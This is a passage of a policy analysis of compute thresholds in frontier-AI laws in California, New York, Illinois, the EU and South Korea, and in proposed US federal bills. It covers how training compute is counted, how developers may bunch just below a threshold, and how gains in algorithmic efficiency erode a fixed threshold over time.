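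Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two states, though Illinois added mandatory outside audits. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended law. But Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the Illinois act's main duties start only in 2028.

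U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have tried to bring the 10^26 threshold back into federal policy. Their June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), uses that threshold and, as California does, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total compute. It would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. If it became law, the California, New York and Illinois laws would probably lose force, and their threshold would become the national one.

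In July the sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but would have a Commerce Department official review it at least every two years. The official could raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The review would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is odd, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute and so are usually a reason to lower the threshold. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill was still in committee in early September.

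Two uses of 10^26 do not trace back to California. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and of non-public weights for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026, the administration restricted access to a model without using a compute threshold. It applied export controls directly to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of concerns that the model could assist cyberattacks (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

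In South Korea, the AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree, which also sets it at 10^26. The duties apply only to systems that meet the threshold, use the most advanced technology, and pose a broad and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. Meeting the threshold is therefore only one of the conditions in South Korea, whereas in California it is enough by itself to make a foundation model a frontier model. The act and the decree both came into force in January 2026.

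| Measure | Compute threshold | Test of company size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25, as a presumption | None | In force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million compute cost | None | Vetoed |
| US export rule, January 2025 | 10^26, for weights that are not public | None | Rescission announced May 2025 |
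| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for fuller duties | In force |
| South Korean decree | 10^26, with other conditions | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for fuller duties | Effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for fuller duties | Effective January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | $50 million revenue; $500 million for fuller duties | Discussion draft |
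| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers | In committee in September |

### The $500 million revenue test

All three states also count a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York requires any frontier developer to publish a basic report on a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments.

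New York originally classified companies by their compute spending. According to Cooley, a developer counted as large if it spent more than $100 million on compute overall and more than $5 million on compute for at least one frontier model. This measured involvement in frontier AI fairly directly, but a regulator would have needed to know the cost of each training run. Companies rarely publish those costs, whereas their accountants already prepare revenue figures.

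Revenue is a worse guide to danger than compute. A laboratory that had raised several billion dollars but sold almost nothing would escape the fuller duties, however powerful its model, while a large retailer that trained one frontier model would be subject to them. The revenue test makes more sense as a measure of which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff. Legislators could then use the compute threshold to decide which models matter and the revenue threshold to decide how much paperwork their developers can handle.

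This second number has been less stable than the first. The June federal draft kept $500 million and added a lower limit. The state laws impose some duties on frontier developers of any size, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the draft would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act had no $500 million test. It defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. Only very large developers would face outside assessments of whether their risk management is adequate.

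Unlike the $500 million test, the new test would cover a heavily funded laboratory with modest sales, but it would still exclude one with no sales. Given a reason, the sponsors were evidently willing to replace a number that three states had adopted.

### Why so many lawmakers use 10^26

The table contains fewer independent decisions than rows, so it shows weaker convergence on 10^26 than it first appears to. New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the two federal bills all worked from California's text. Bullock describes parts of the June draft as "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. The export rule came from the administration that had issued the executive order. That leaves perhaps four real choices of number: the executive order, the EU negotiations, California's first bill and the South Korean decree. In one of the three that followed the order, lawmakers tried 10^26 and gave it up.

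Copied drafting is enough to explain most of the American pattern. Biden's order used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which then appeared in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and both federal bills. The repeated wording suggests copying, because a drafter who wanted to match only the number could have written "computational operations" instead. European drafters, who wrote their own definition, refer only to floating-point operations. Legislative staff are short of time, few of them can judge whether 5 × 10^25 would be better, and a number that another government has already used is easier to defend than a new one.

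People often copy a number because they want to match others, so copying and coordination are compatible. But if a drafter would have used 10^26 even if everyone else was about to abandon it, the drafter was only borrowing the number, not trying to coordinate.

New York offers the best evidence that lawmakers wanted to match another state's definition. Its legislature had already passed a workable definition, but gave up its own cost tests to adopt California's. When Hochul signed the original act, she described the aim as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". But she could read California's law, whereas Schelling's players in New York City had to guess where the other would go. The focal-point explanation therefore applies better to a legislature that acts early and has to guess what later ones will do, and there is no good evidence that Wiener or Newsom was thinking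 about this when they used 10^26.

Another possible explanation is that common rules make compliance cheaper. Supporters of the federal bills make this argument. According to the lawmakers' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Morrison Foerster expects New York's amendments to make it somewhat easier to comply in several states. But the savings come mostly from common duties. A company with a model at 3 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer in Illinois, with the same costs, whether the state had chosen 10^26 or 2 × 10^26. It saves money because New York and California now accept the same safety framework and model report. A common threshold mainly helps companies whose models are near it, which can make one calculation instead of several.

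The states also kept differences that cost companies money. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million and California $1 million, and Illinois requires audits that the other two do not. If the states had shared a threshold mainly to save companies money, matching their reporting deadlines would have been another obvious step. It seems more likely that each legislature wanted its own policy on the matters it cared about and accepted the existing threshold.

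Lobbying accounts for some of the changes to the rules that accompany the compute threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and the law that replaced it required much less of them. In New York, the amendments removed an annual audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A revenue test also had industry support. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed limiting a transparency law to companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research and capital spending. The FRONTIER Act's billion-dollar spending test resembles that proposal, though this may be a coincidence.

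But lobbying does not explain the compute threshold very well. New York's act used 10^26 before and after the amendments, and removing the $100 million cost test broadened the definition of a frontier model in one respect, since a training run above 10^26 now counts even if it costs less than that. Companies presumably preferred 10^26 to the EU's 10^25, which may have helped keep American legislators from choosing the lower number, but that preference cannot explain why none of them chose a higher one.

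The FRONTIER Act gives the focal-point reading some support. Its sponsors rewrote the revenue test, added a spending test and created a third tier of developers, so they were not just copying the definitions unread, yet they kept 10^26. They may have thought it was the right number, but more likely they kept it because any replacement would have started an argument with no obvious place to end, the problem Schelling summed up as "If not here, where?" The revenue test was easier to change because it had a visible defect and the sponsors could explain how a spending test would fix it, whereas nobody can point to a comparable fact that makes 2 × 10^26 better than 10^26.

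South Korea's choice of 10^26 is harder to interpret. Its officials wrote in another language and for another legal system, so they cannot have picked up the number by reusing California's wording, and both 10^25 and 10^26 were already well known. They may have chosen 10^26 to match the American threshold, since many of the companies concerned are American, or they may equally have chosen it because the higher threshold would spare South Korean developers, who were trying to catch up.

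The evidence suggests that 10^26 spread mainly because drafters copied it, and has since become a convention among American lawmakers, who have some reason to expect each other to use it. The number no longer depends on the order that introduced it. California adopted it eight months after Trump revoked that order, and a Republican congressman has since put it into two federal bills. This is decent evidence that an arbitrary number can last when nobody has much reason to change it, but no American legislature has yet kept 10^26 when it badly wanted a different threshold.

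### Why the EU and US numbers have not merged

The EU negotiators wanted a different threshold and abandoned 10^26 within eight days, but they still chose a power of ten. If GPT-4 was the target, 1.5 × 10^25 would also have covered it, and 5 × 10^24 would have left more room for error. As in Schelling's money puzzle, there was more than one round number to choose from, and the American precedent was too weak to keep the negotiators at 10^26 once they had a substantive reason to prefer 10^25.

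The two thresholds differ because the rules had different purposes, which no single number could have served in late 2023. Biden's order was meant to warn officials about models that did not exist yet, so its threshold was above the frontier. The EU Act imposes extra duties on models that match the most advanced ones available, so its threshold had to be below the frontier on the day the law was agreed.

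The Commission can also set a lower threshold more safely than an American state can, because it can correct individual classifications. The provider of a harmless model above 10^25 can contest its classification, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below 10^25. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it have neither procedure. They classify foundation models as frontier models only by whether they exceed 10^26, so officials could not exempt harmless models that a lower threshold would cover.

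EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but the same model is not a frontier model under California, New York or Illinois law. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took no more than 10^26 operations, which suggests that important models fall between the two thresholds.

Nobody has a strong incentive to align the EU and American thresholds just for the sake of matching. American states imitate each other partly because they regulate the same companies under the same Constitution and face the same threat that Congress will override them. The EU faces no such threat, and the pressure to raise its threshold comes mostly from the growth of training compute, which has pushed many more models above it. Even with a common threshold, a developer selling in both markets would still need two calculations and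 two sets of documents, because the two systems count operations differently and impose different duties once the threshold is crossed.

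## What counts towards a compute threshold

Two companies can both promise to stay below 10^26 operations and still disagree about whether one of them has exceeded that limit, because someone has to decide which operations count towards the total.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to run an older model that wrote some of the training text (synthetic data). The two training stages total 9 × 10^25, just below a threshold of 10^26, but including the synthetic data raises the total to 1.1 × 10^26, just above the threshold.

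If 10^26 operations is a trigger, as in California, whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts determines whether the developer must publish a report. The question would matter more if the threshold were a ceiling, because a rival that counted this compute would conclude that the developer had broken its promise, while the developer could honestly believe it had kept it.

| Item | EU guidelines | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Original RAISE Act |
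|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Not specified |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless publicly accessible | Not specified | Not specified |
| Training of a teacher model | Need not count | Not specified | Separate test for distilled models |
| Failed runs | Failed experiments need not count | Not specified | Left out of the cost test |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered in some cases | Covered, but with no release report | Covered, with exceptions |

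### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data

SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, so the hypothetical model's reinforcement learning counts. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same sentence as SB 53.

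The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such changes need little or no training compute, so the definition makes no sense in a sentence about counting operations. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria.

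Neither state law mentions synthetic data. The developer could argue that it finished generating the text before "the original training run" began. A regulator could reply that the law only gives examples of what to include, and that the developer generated the text solely to train this model. The developer's reading is probably more natural, but relying on it would be risky. New York may settle the matter for its own law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules.

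The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, as a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible, and covers samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100.

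Whether discarded samples count can matter as much as whether synthetic data counts at all. If the hypothetical developer also kept one sample in ten, counting only the kept samples would add 2 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 9.2 × 10^25, still below 10^26.

The invented model is far above the EU's threshold however its compute is counted, but the same question would arise in the EU for a model a tenth of its size. Training the smaller model would take 9 × 10^24 operations, and its synthetic data would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, that model would be over the threshold. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they do show how the Commission will enforce it. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines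 for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### Teacher models and reward models

When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, so a rough count of the rest did little harm. A 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describes how this changed. The usual method adds pretraining compute to post-training compute. It leaves out the compute used for synthetic data, for the teacher models used in distillation, and for reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

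These omissions can be large. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as pretraining it, though Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The invented model's share is higher, at a third.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model can learn from the scores that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next token, not just from its finished text. DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. A full account of the student's compute would include training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the scores.

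The European Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train the teacher model. There is a good argument for this, since one teacher can train ten students, and adding all of its compute to each would make every student's total at least as large as the teacher's. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students would be arbitrary, and the developer may not know at the outset how many there will be. But leaving out the teacher's compute means that a student can gain much of the ability of a model far above the threshold while its own total stays far below it.

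Even with written guidelines, lawyers can disagree about what counts. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reads them as attributing the original model's compute to its distilled versions. This reading seems to contradict the guidelines' annex on counting compute, but it has some support elsewhere in them. The Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart.

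The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) covered distilled models without counting the teacher's compute. It classed a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. At Clark's 2024 chip prices, that would have paid for about 7 × 10^24 operations. The Act defined distillation to include training on a larger model's output, so it would also have covered some training on synthetic data, if the smaller model ended up with similar capabilities.

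Now that the amendments have removed this test, the effect depends on who owns the teacher model. A company that trained its own teacher with more than 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, so if the student model falls below the threshold, the company mainly avoids having to file a report. A company that distilled somebody else's model might have no duties.

Reward models raise a similar problem. The Commission does not count the compute used to train them towards the threshold, although Epoch AI points out that the quality of their scores determines how much a model gains from reinforcement learning.

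Even a complete count would treat every operation as equally useful. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o, using less than a tenth as much additional compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent, partly because o1 also reasons for longer before it answers. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the score. A regulator could give reinforcement learning more weight, but nobody knows how much more, and developers could dispute the figure it chose.

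### Failed runs and repeated calculations

The European Commission does not require developers to count compute used for safety testing, or compute that is useful only for what people learn from it, such as exploratory research or a failed experiment in generating data. A developer that keeps one in a hundred samples from a batch of synthetic data must count all the compute used to generate the batch, but it need not count the compute for a failed batch from which it keeps nothing. This distinction is defensible because only the first batch affects the model, but it makes the total depend on how the developer describes its work.

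The guidelines do not cover a pretraining run that fails partway through. By the same logic, a developer that restarts from scratch could leave out the failed attempt. If it resumes from a saved copy of the model, it should count the compute used to produce that copy.

The original RAISE Act addressed failed runs only in its cost test, which covered the "final training run". The blog post *RTFB the RAISE Act* expected the test's $100 million minimum to mostly determine which models the law covered. The invented model supports this. At Clark's price of $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $62 million to train, or $76 million with the synthetic data. Both figures are below the minimum, so the original act would not have covered it. But the act used average published cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer, and a higher price could have brought the model within the law.

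To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the work from about six operations per parameter for each token to about eight. The Commission lets developers leave the repeated work out of their totals, and the American laws do not mention it. If the hypothetical developer's 6 × 10^25 operations came from the 6ND formula, its chips might have performed 8 × 10^25. With reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, not counting the synthetic data.

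### Models that another company modifies

Under the EU guidelines, a company that adapts a model it did not train generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original that took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. If the original was in the systemic-risk category, so is the modified version.

The European Commission chose a proportion because each token of additional training takes more compute in a larger model. Fine-tuning a model with ten times the parameters on the same text takes about ten times the compute, so a fixed limit, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, would treat equal modifications differently. The Commission does not explain why it chose a third rather than a quarter or a half, and it accepts that few modifications may currently reach that threshold.

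If a modifier does not know how much compute the original systemic-risk model took and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, a modifier that knows the original took 6 × 10^25 operations can use 2 × 10^25, about six times as much, before it becomes a provider.

SB 53 has no comparable rule. A company probably does not become a frontier developer under it by fine-tuning a model that someone else trained, because Counsel Stack's text of the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. The law does add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, which might suggest that even slight fine-tuning of a frontier model creates another one.

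### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. A provider's duties under EU law generally begin when it places a model on the market. The European Commission says this can include internal use if the model is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps the company's researchers does not seem to meet either condition.

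In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past 10^26 operations, whether or not it plans to release it. But the public report on a new model is due only when the model is deployed, which both laws define as making it available to a third party. New York's amended act partly covers models that haven't been deployed, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. These are normally due every three months, according to the New York State Senate's text.

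New York's original act defined deployment to include the developer's own use of a model, except for training, developing or evaluating it. These exceptions did not clearly cover using the model to help build its successor, so that use might have counted as deployment.

### How exact an estimate can be

Once developers know what to count, they still have to measure it. The European Commission accepts the 6ND formula for suitable models, and also a calculation from hardware:

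C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak operations per second of each chip, and U the share of that peak that the chips achieve. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. With an assumed U of 50 per cent, training took about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, slightly above the threshold of 10^23 that the Commission uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. If U were 40 per cent, the total would be about 8.6 × 10^22, below the threshold.

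Developers have records of their chips' performance, so they can usually make a better estimate than one that assumes a round percentage. Still, the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer could properly report 8 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. The allowance is reasonable, particularly since developers must make their first estimate before pretraining starts, but it makes the uncertainty around the threshold wider than the gap between the invented model's two totals.

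### Do developers stay just below the line?

A compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Economists use the term "bunching" for a cluster of cases on the favourable side of a threshold, and they have studied it closely in French employment law.

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee and report detailed information about their staff to the labour ministry, among other requirements. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) measured the effect of these rules using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

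Their method depends on knowing what the distribution of firm sizes would look like without the law. The number of firms usually falls with size according to a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The French data depart from that line around 50 employees, with a bulge of firms just below 50, a sharp drop between 49 and 50, and a valley above 50. The line then resumes at a lower level. American firms show no such bulge.

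The valley exists because a firm that would naturally have 52 employees can avoid the extra costs by stopping at 49 and loses little by doing so, while a firm that would naturally have 200 would lose far more than it saved. In an example with invented costs, Garicano and colleagues calculate that no firm would choose a size between 50 and about 60. Real data are less tidy because records contain errors and firms take time to adjust.

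The sizes of the bulge, the valley and the drop in the line beyond them indicate how costly the rules are. The researchers estimated that the rules cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. These figures cover all the effects of the rules, including unemployment, and not just the harm from bunching.

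AI developers could have a similar reason to keep training runs just below a threshold. If loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05, reducing a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 raises the loss by only about half a per cent. Some developers might accept that to avoid extra duties. Reducing a run from 3 × 10^26 would raise the loss by more than 5 per cent, which hardly any developer would accept just to avoid filing a report. In California, the incentive is weaker for a company that has already trained a model above the threshold, because it remains a frontier developer however much compute it uses for the next one.

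Public estimates are too imprecise to test this. Epoch AI adds pretraining and post-training compute but leaves out synthetic data, so it would put the invented model at 9 × 10^25 even with perfect information. In practice it often has to guess, for example about which base model o1 used. Such estimates are precise enough to distinguish a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^26 and to show how compute grows over several years, but not to show reliably which side of 10^26 a model is on when the two possible totals differ by about a fifth.

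Even with better measurements, bunching below the 10^26 threshold would be hard to detect. The French researchers had headcounts for a whole country's firms and a well-established pattern to compare them with. Few AI models come near 10^26 operations, and the typical size of a training run changes too quickly to provide a stable baseline. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took no more than 10^26 operations to train. This could reflect bunching, but it could equally reflect efficient training, and the disclosure does not show whether the models cluster near the threshold.

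Regulators could learn more than outsiders, but not from notifications alone. In the EU, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must report its compute estimate to two significant figures. Providers below the threshold must monitor their compute but do not have to report it. Notifications could therefore reveal unusually few models just above the threshold, but not unusually many just below it. To check for the latter, the Commission would have to request the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for most other general-purpose models.

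## Why compute thresholds become less accurate, and the cost of updating them

Even an accurate count of operations measures only how much computation went into a model. Lawmakers use it because they expect models built with more computation to be more dangerous. In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether that expectation is reliable enough to write into law.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended the use of compute thresholds, though they called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They did so mainly because developers can estimate training compute cheaply and in advance, and outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Developers also can't easily avoid a threshold by using less compute, because the same methods with less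 compute usually produce a weaker model. Other measures track risk better but come too late, since nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but researchers had found these patterns in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, so they don't justify putting a threshold there. At the time, no deployed model met the American threshold and only a handful met the European one. Lawmakers were therefore assuming that new dangers would appear at larger scales, and Hooker argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities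 appear at which scale.

Hooker also listed small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This comparison understates how well compute tracks capability, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens, the D in the 6ND formula. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Training took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon had 22 times the parameters but only about five times the compute. Still, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered only Falcon, the weaker model.

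Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. In their scheme, a model above the compute threshold gets a closer look but is not presumed dangerous. Tests of the model then determine which safeguards it needs. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, but should let the developer drop them if they prove unnecessary.

The argument that compute is only a first filter is a good answer to complaints about harmless models above the threshold, since evaluators will find that they are harmless and the mistake wastes some time and money. It is a much weaker answer to complaints about dangerous models below the threshold, because those models may never be tested. The EU can partly remedy this by using its power to designate smaller models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that American bills tend to combine a high compute threshold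 with tests of cost or revenue. They therefore depend more on the filter being right.

### More models above the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models the thresholds will cover. They project the total compute developers will use for training and divide it among models of different sizes based on the pattern of past years, when developers trained a few very large models and many smaller ones. They then count the models that exceed each threshold.

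| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 103 to 306 | 165 |
| 10^26 operations | 45 to 148 | 81 |

When the EU agreed its threshold in December 2023, Hacker could name only two models that might exceed it and guessed that there were one or two more. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. Its projections show the same trend as Kumar and Manning's, and it concludes that regulators will have to either handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. It adds that its projections probably become too low as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because models just above the threshold are less likely to be notable enough for its database and their developers are less likely to publish details.

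Whether 165 models is too many depends on what the law is for. The EU Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That can't be true of 165 models at once, so the presumption will be wrong about most of them by the Act's own definition. California's law addresses catastrophic harm, and a model that could help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. Under that law, a long list of frontier models may just mean that many models are worth watching.

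Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should raise a threshold of this kind if experience shows that models just above it pose little risk. They also expect falling chip prices to bring smaller companies within its scope. If the price of computation fell by 30 per cent a year, the run of 10^26 operations that Clark priced at $104 million in 2024 would cost about $51 million two years later, and more companies could afford it.

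The forecasts also assume that developers will keep using compute roughly as they have in the past. If leading companies improve their models through better methods instead of larger training runs, fewer models than expected will exceed 10^26. The regulator's list would then be shorter for a reason unrelated to the models' safety.

### More capability below the threshold

A fixed compute threshold misses more models over time because algorithms become more efficient. Developers learn to remove duplicated and low-quality text from their training data, design models that waste less computation, and choose better training settings. Each improvement lets them reach the same capability with fewer operations.

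To measure this, researchers have to know when an old model and a new one are equally capable. This is hard to tell from ordinary benchmarks, because within a few years or even months most new models score close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale that gives every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty score. Researchers can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability score falls by a factor of about six each year.

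At that rate, a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly. Suppose that a capability needs C₀ operations today and that the requirement falls by a factor g each year. After t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The requirement has fallen to a tenth of its original level when g^t = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year and g is 6, it falls tenfold in 2.303 / 1.792, or about 1.3 years. If g is only 3, this takes 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. A capability that once needed 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would then need only 10^25, the European one.

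In the just over three years from Biden's order of October 2023 to December 2026, the compute needed for a capability that first took 10^26 operations would have fallen to about 3 × 10^24 if g is 3, and to about 4 × 10^23 if g is 6. Even if g were only 1.5, it would have fallen to less than a third of the original amount. These figures are rough because g is an average over many abilities and years, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall more slowly. Also, only developers who know the newest methods can benefit from them. But the threshold would not cover the same capabilities for long at any plausible value of g.

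Better post-training has a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, even though fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. So a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might perform like one trained with 10^26 or more. They recommended leaving post-training out of the count because it used little compute, was hard to track and was not included in the scaling laws. Reinforcement learning has since come to use too much compute to ignore, and the EU and American rules count it, though they give that compute no more weight than pretraining compute.

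The timing of recent progress loosely fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in two recent years as in the two years before, with growth speeding up in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete grew 40 per cent faster from October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The match isn't exact, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, five months after the first change.

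No training compute threshold can account for the compute a model uses to answer questions, because a developer can increase that compute after release without changing the training total. Lowering the threshold would cover more models at release, but the regulator could not use it to identify which of them had since become more dangerous.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its models

Outsiders had to infer most of this from estimates until 4 December 2026, when Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train. Many took considerably less. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities.

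The disclosure points to a problem with laws that set their threshold at 10^26 operations. California does not count a Claude model below that threshold as a frontier model, so Anthropic does not have to publish a report when it releases one. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. A competitor whose only models resembled the Claude models below the threshold would have none of the law's duties for frontier developers. The same will be true in New York and Illinois when their laws take effect.

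In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos and Fable, the lines above Opus in Anthropic's range, used more than the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the threshold, and that Opus 5.0 possibly was as well. If Nesov is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's best models but misses many of those just behind them.

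Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. So Nesov, who follows training compute closely, had probably placed several models on the wrong side of the threshold. Lawmakers rely on the same kind of public estimate when they choose a threshold, and regulators have little else to check it against.

The consequences are more serious for international agreements that would use compute to stop or slow development. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. By Clark's figures for 2024 chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes 10,000 chips about 145 days. If better methods achieved the same result with 10^25 operations, 1,000 chips could do it in the same time. Inspectors would then have to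 find much smaller clusters, and another reply to the post concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A's designers had assumed.

Nesov was less alarmed, because what matters is the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. Both the operation count and the efficiency gain are guesses, and by the same reasoning, the requirement will keep falling as methods improve. Compute may also still matter for research despite the disclosure. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to discover better methods.

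### Which way should the number move?

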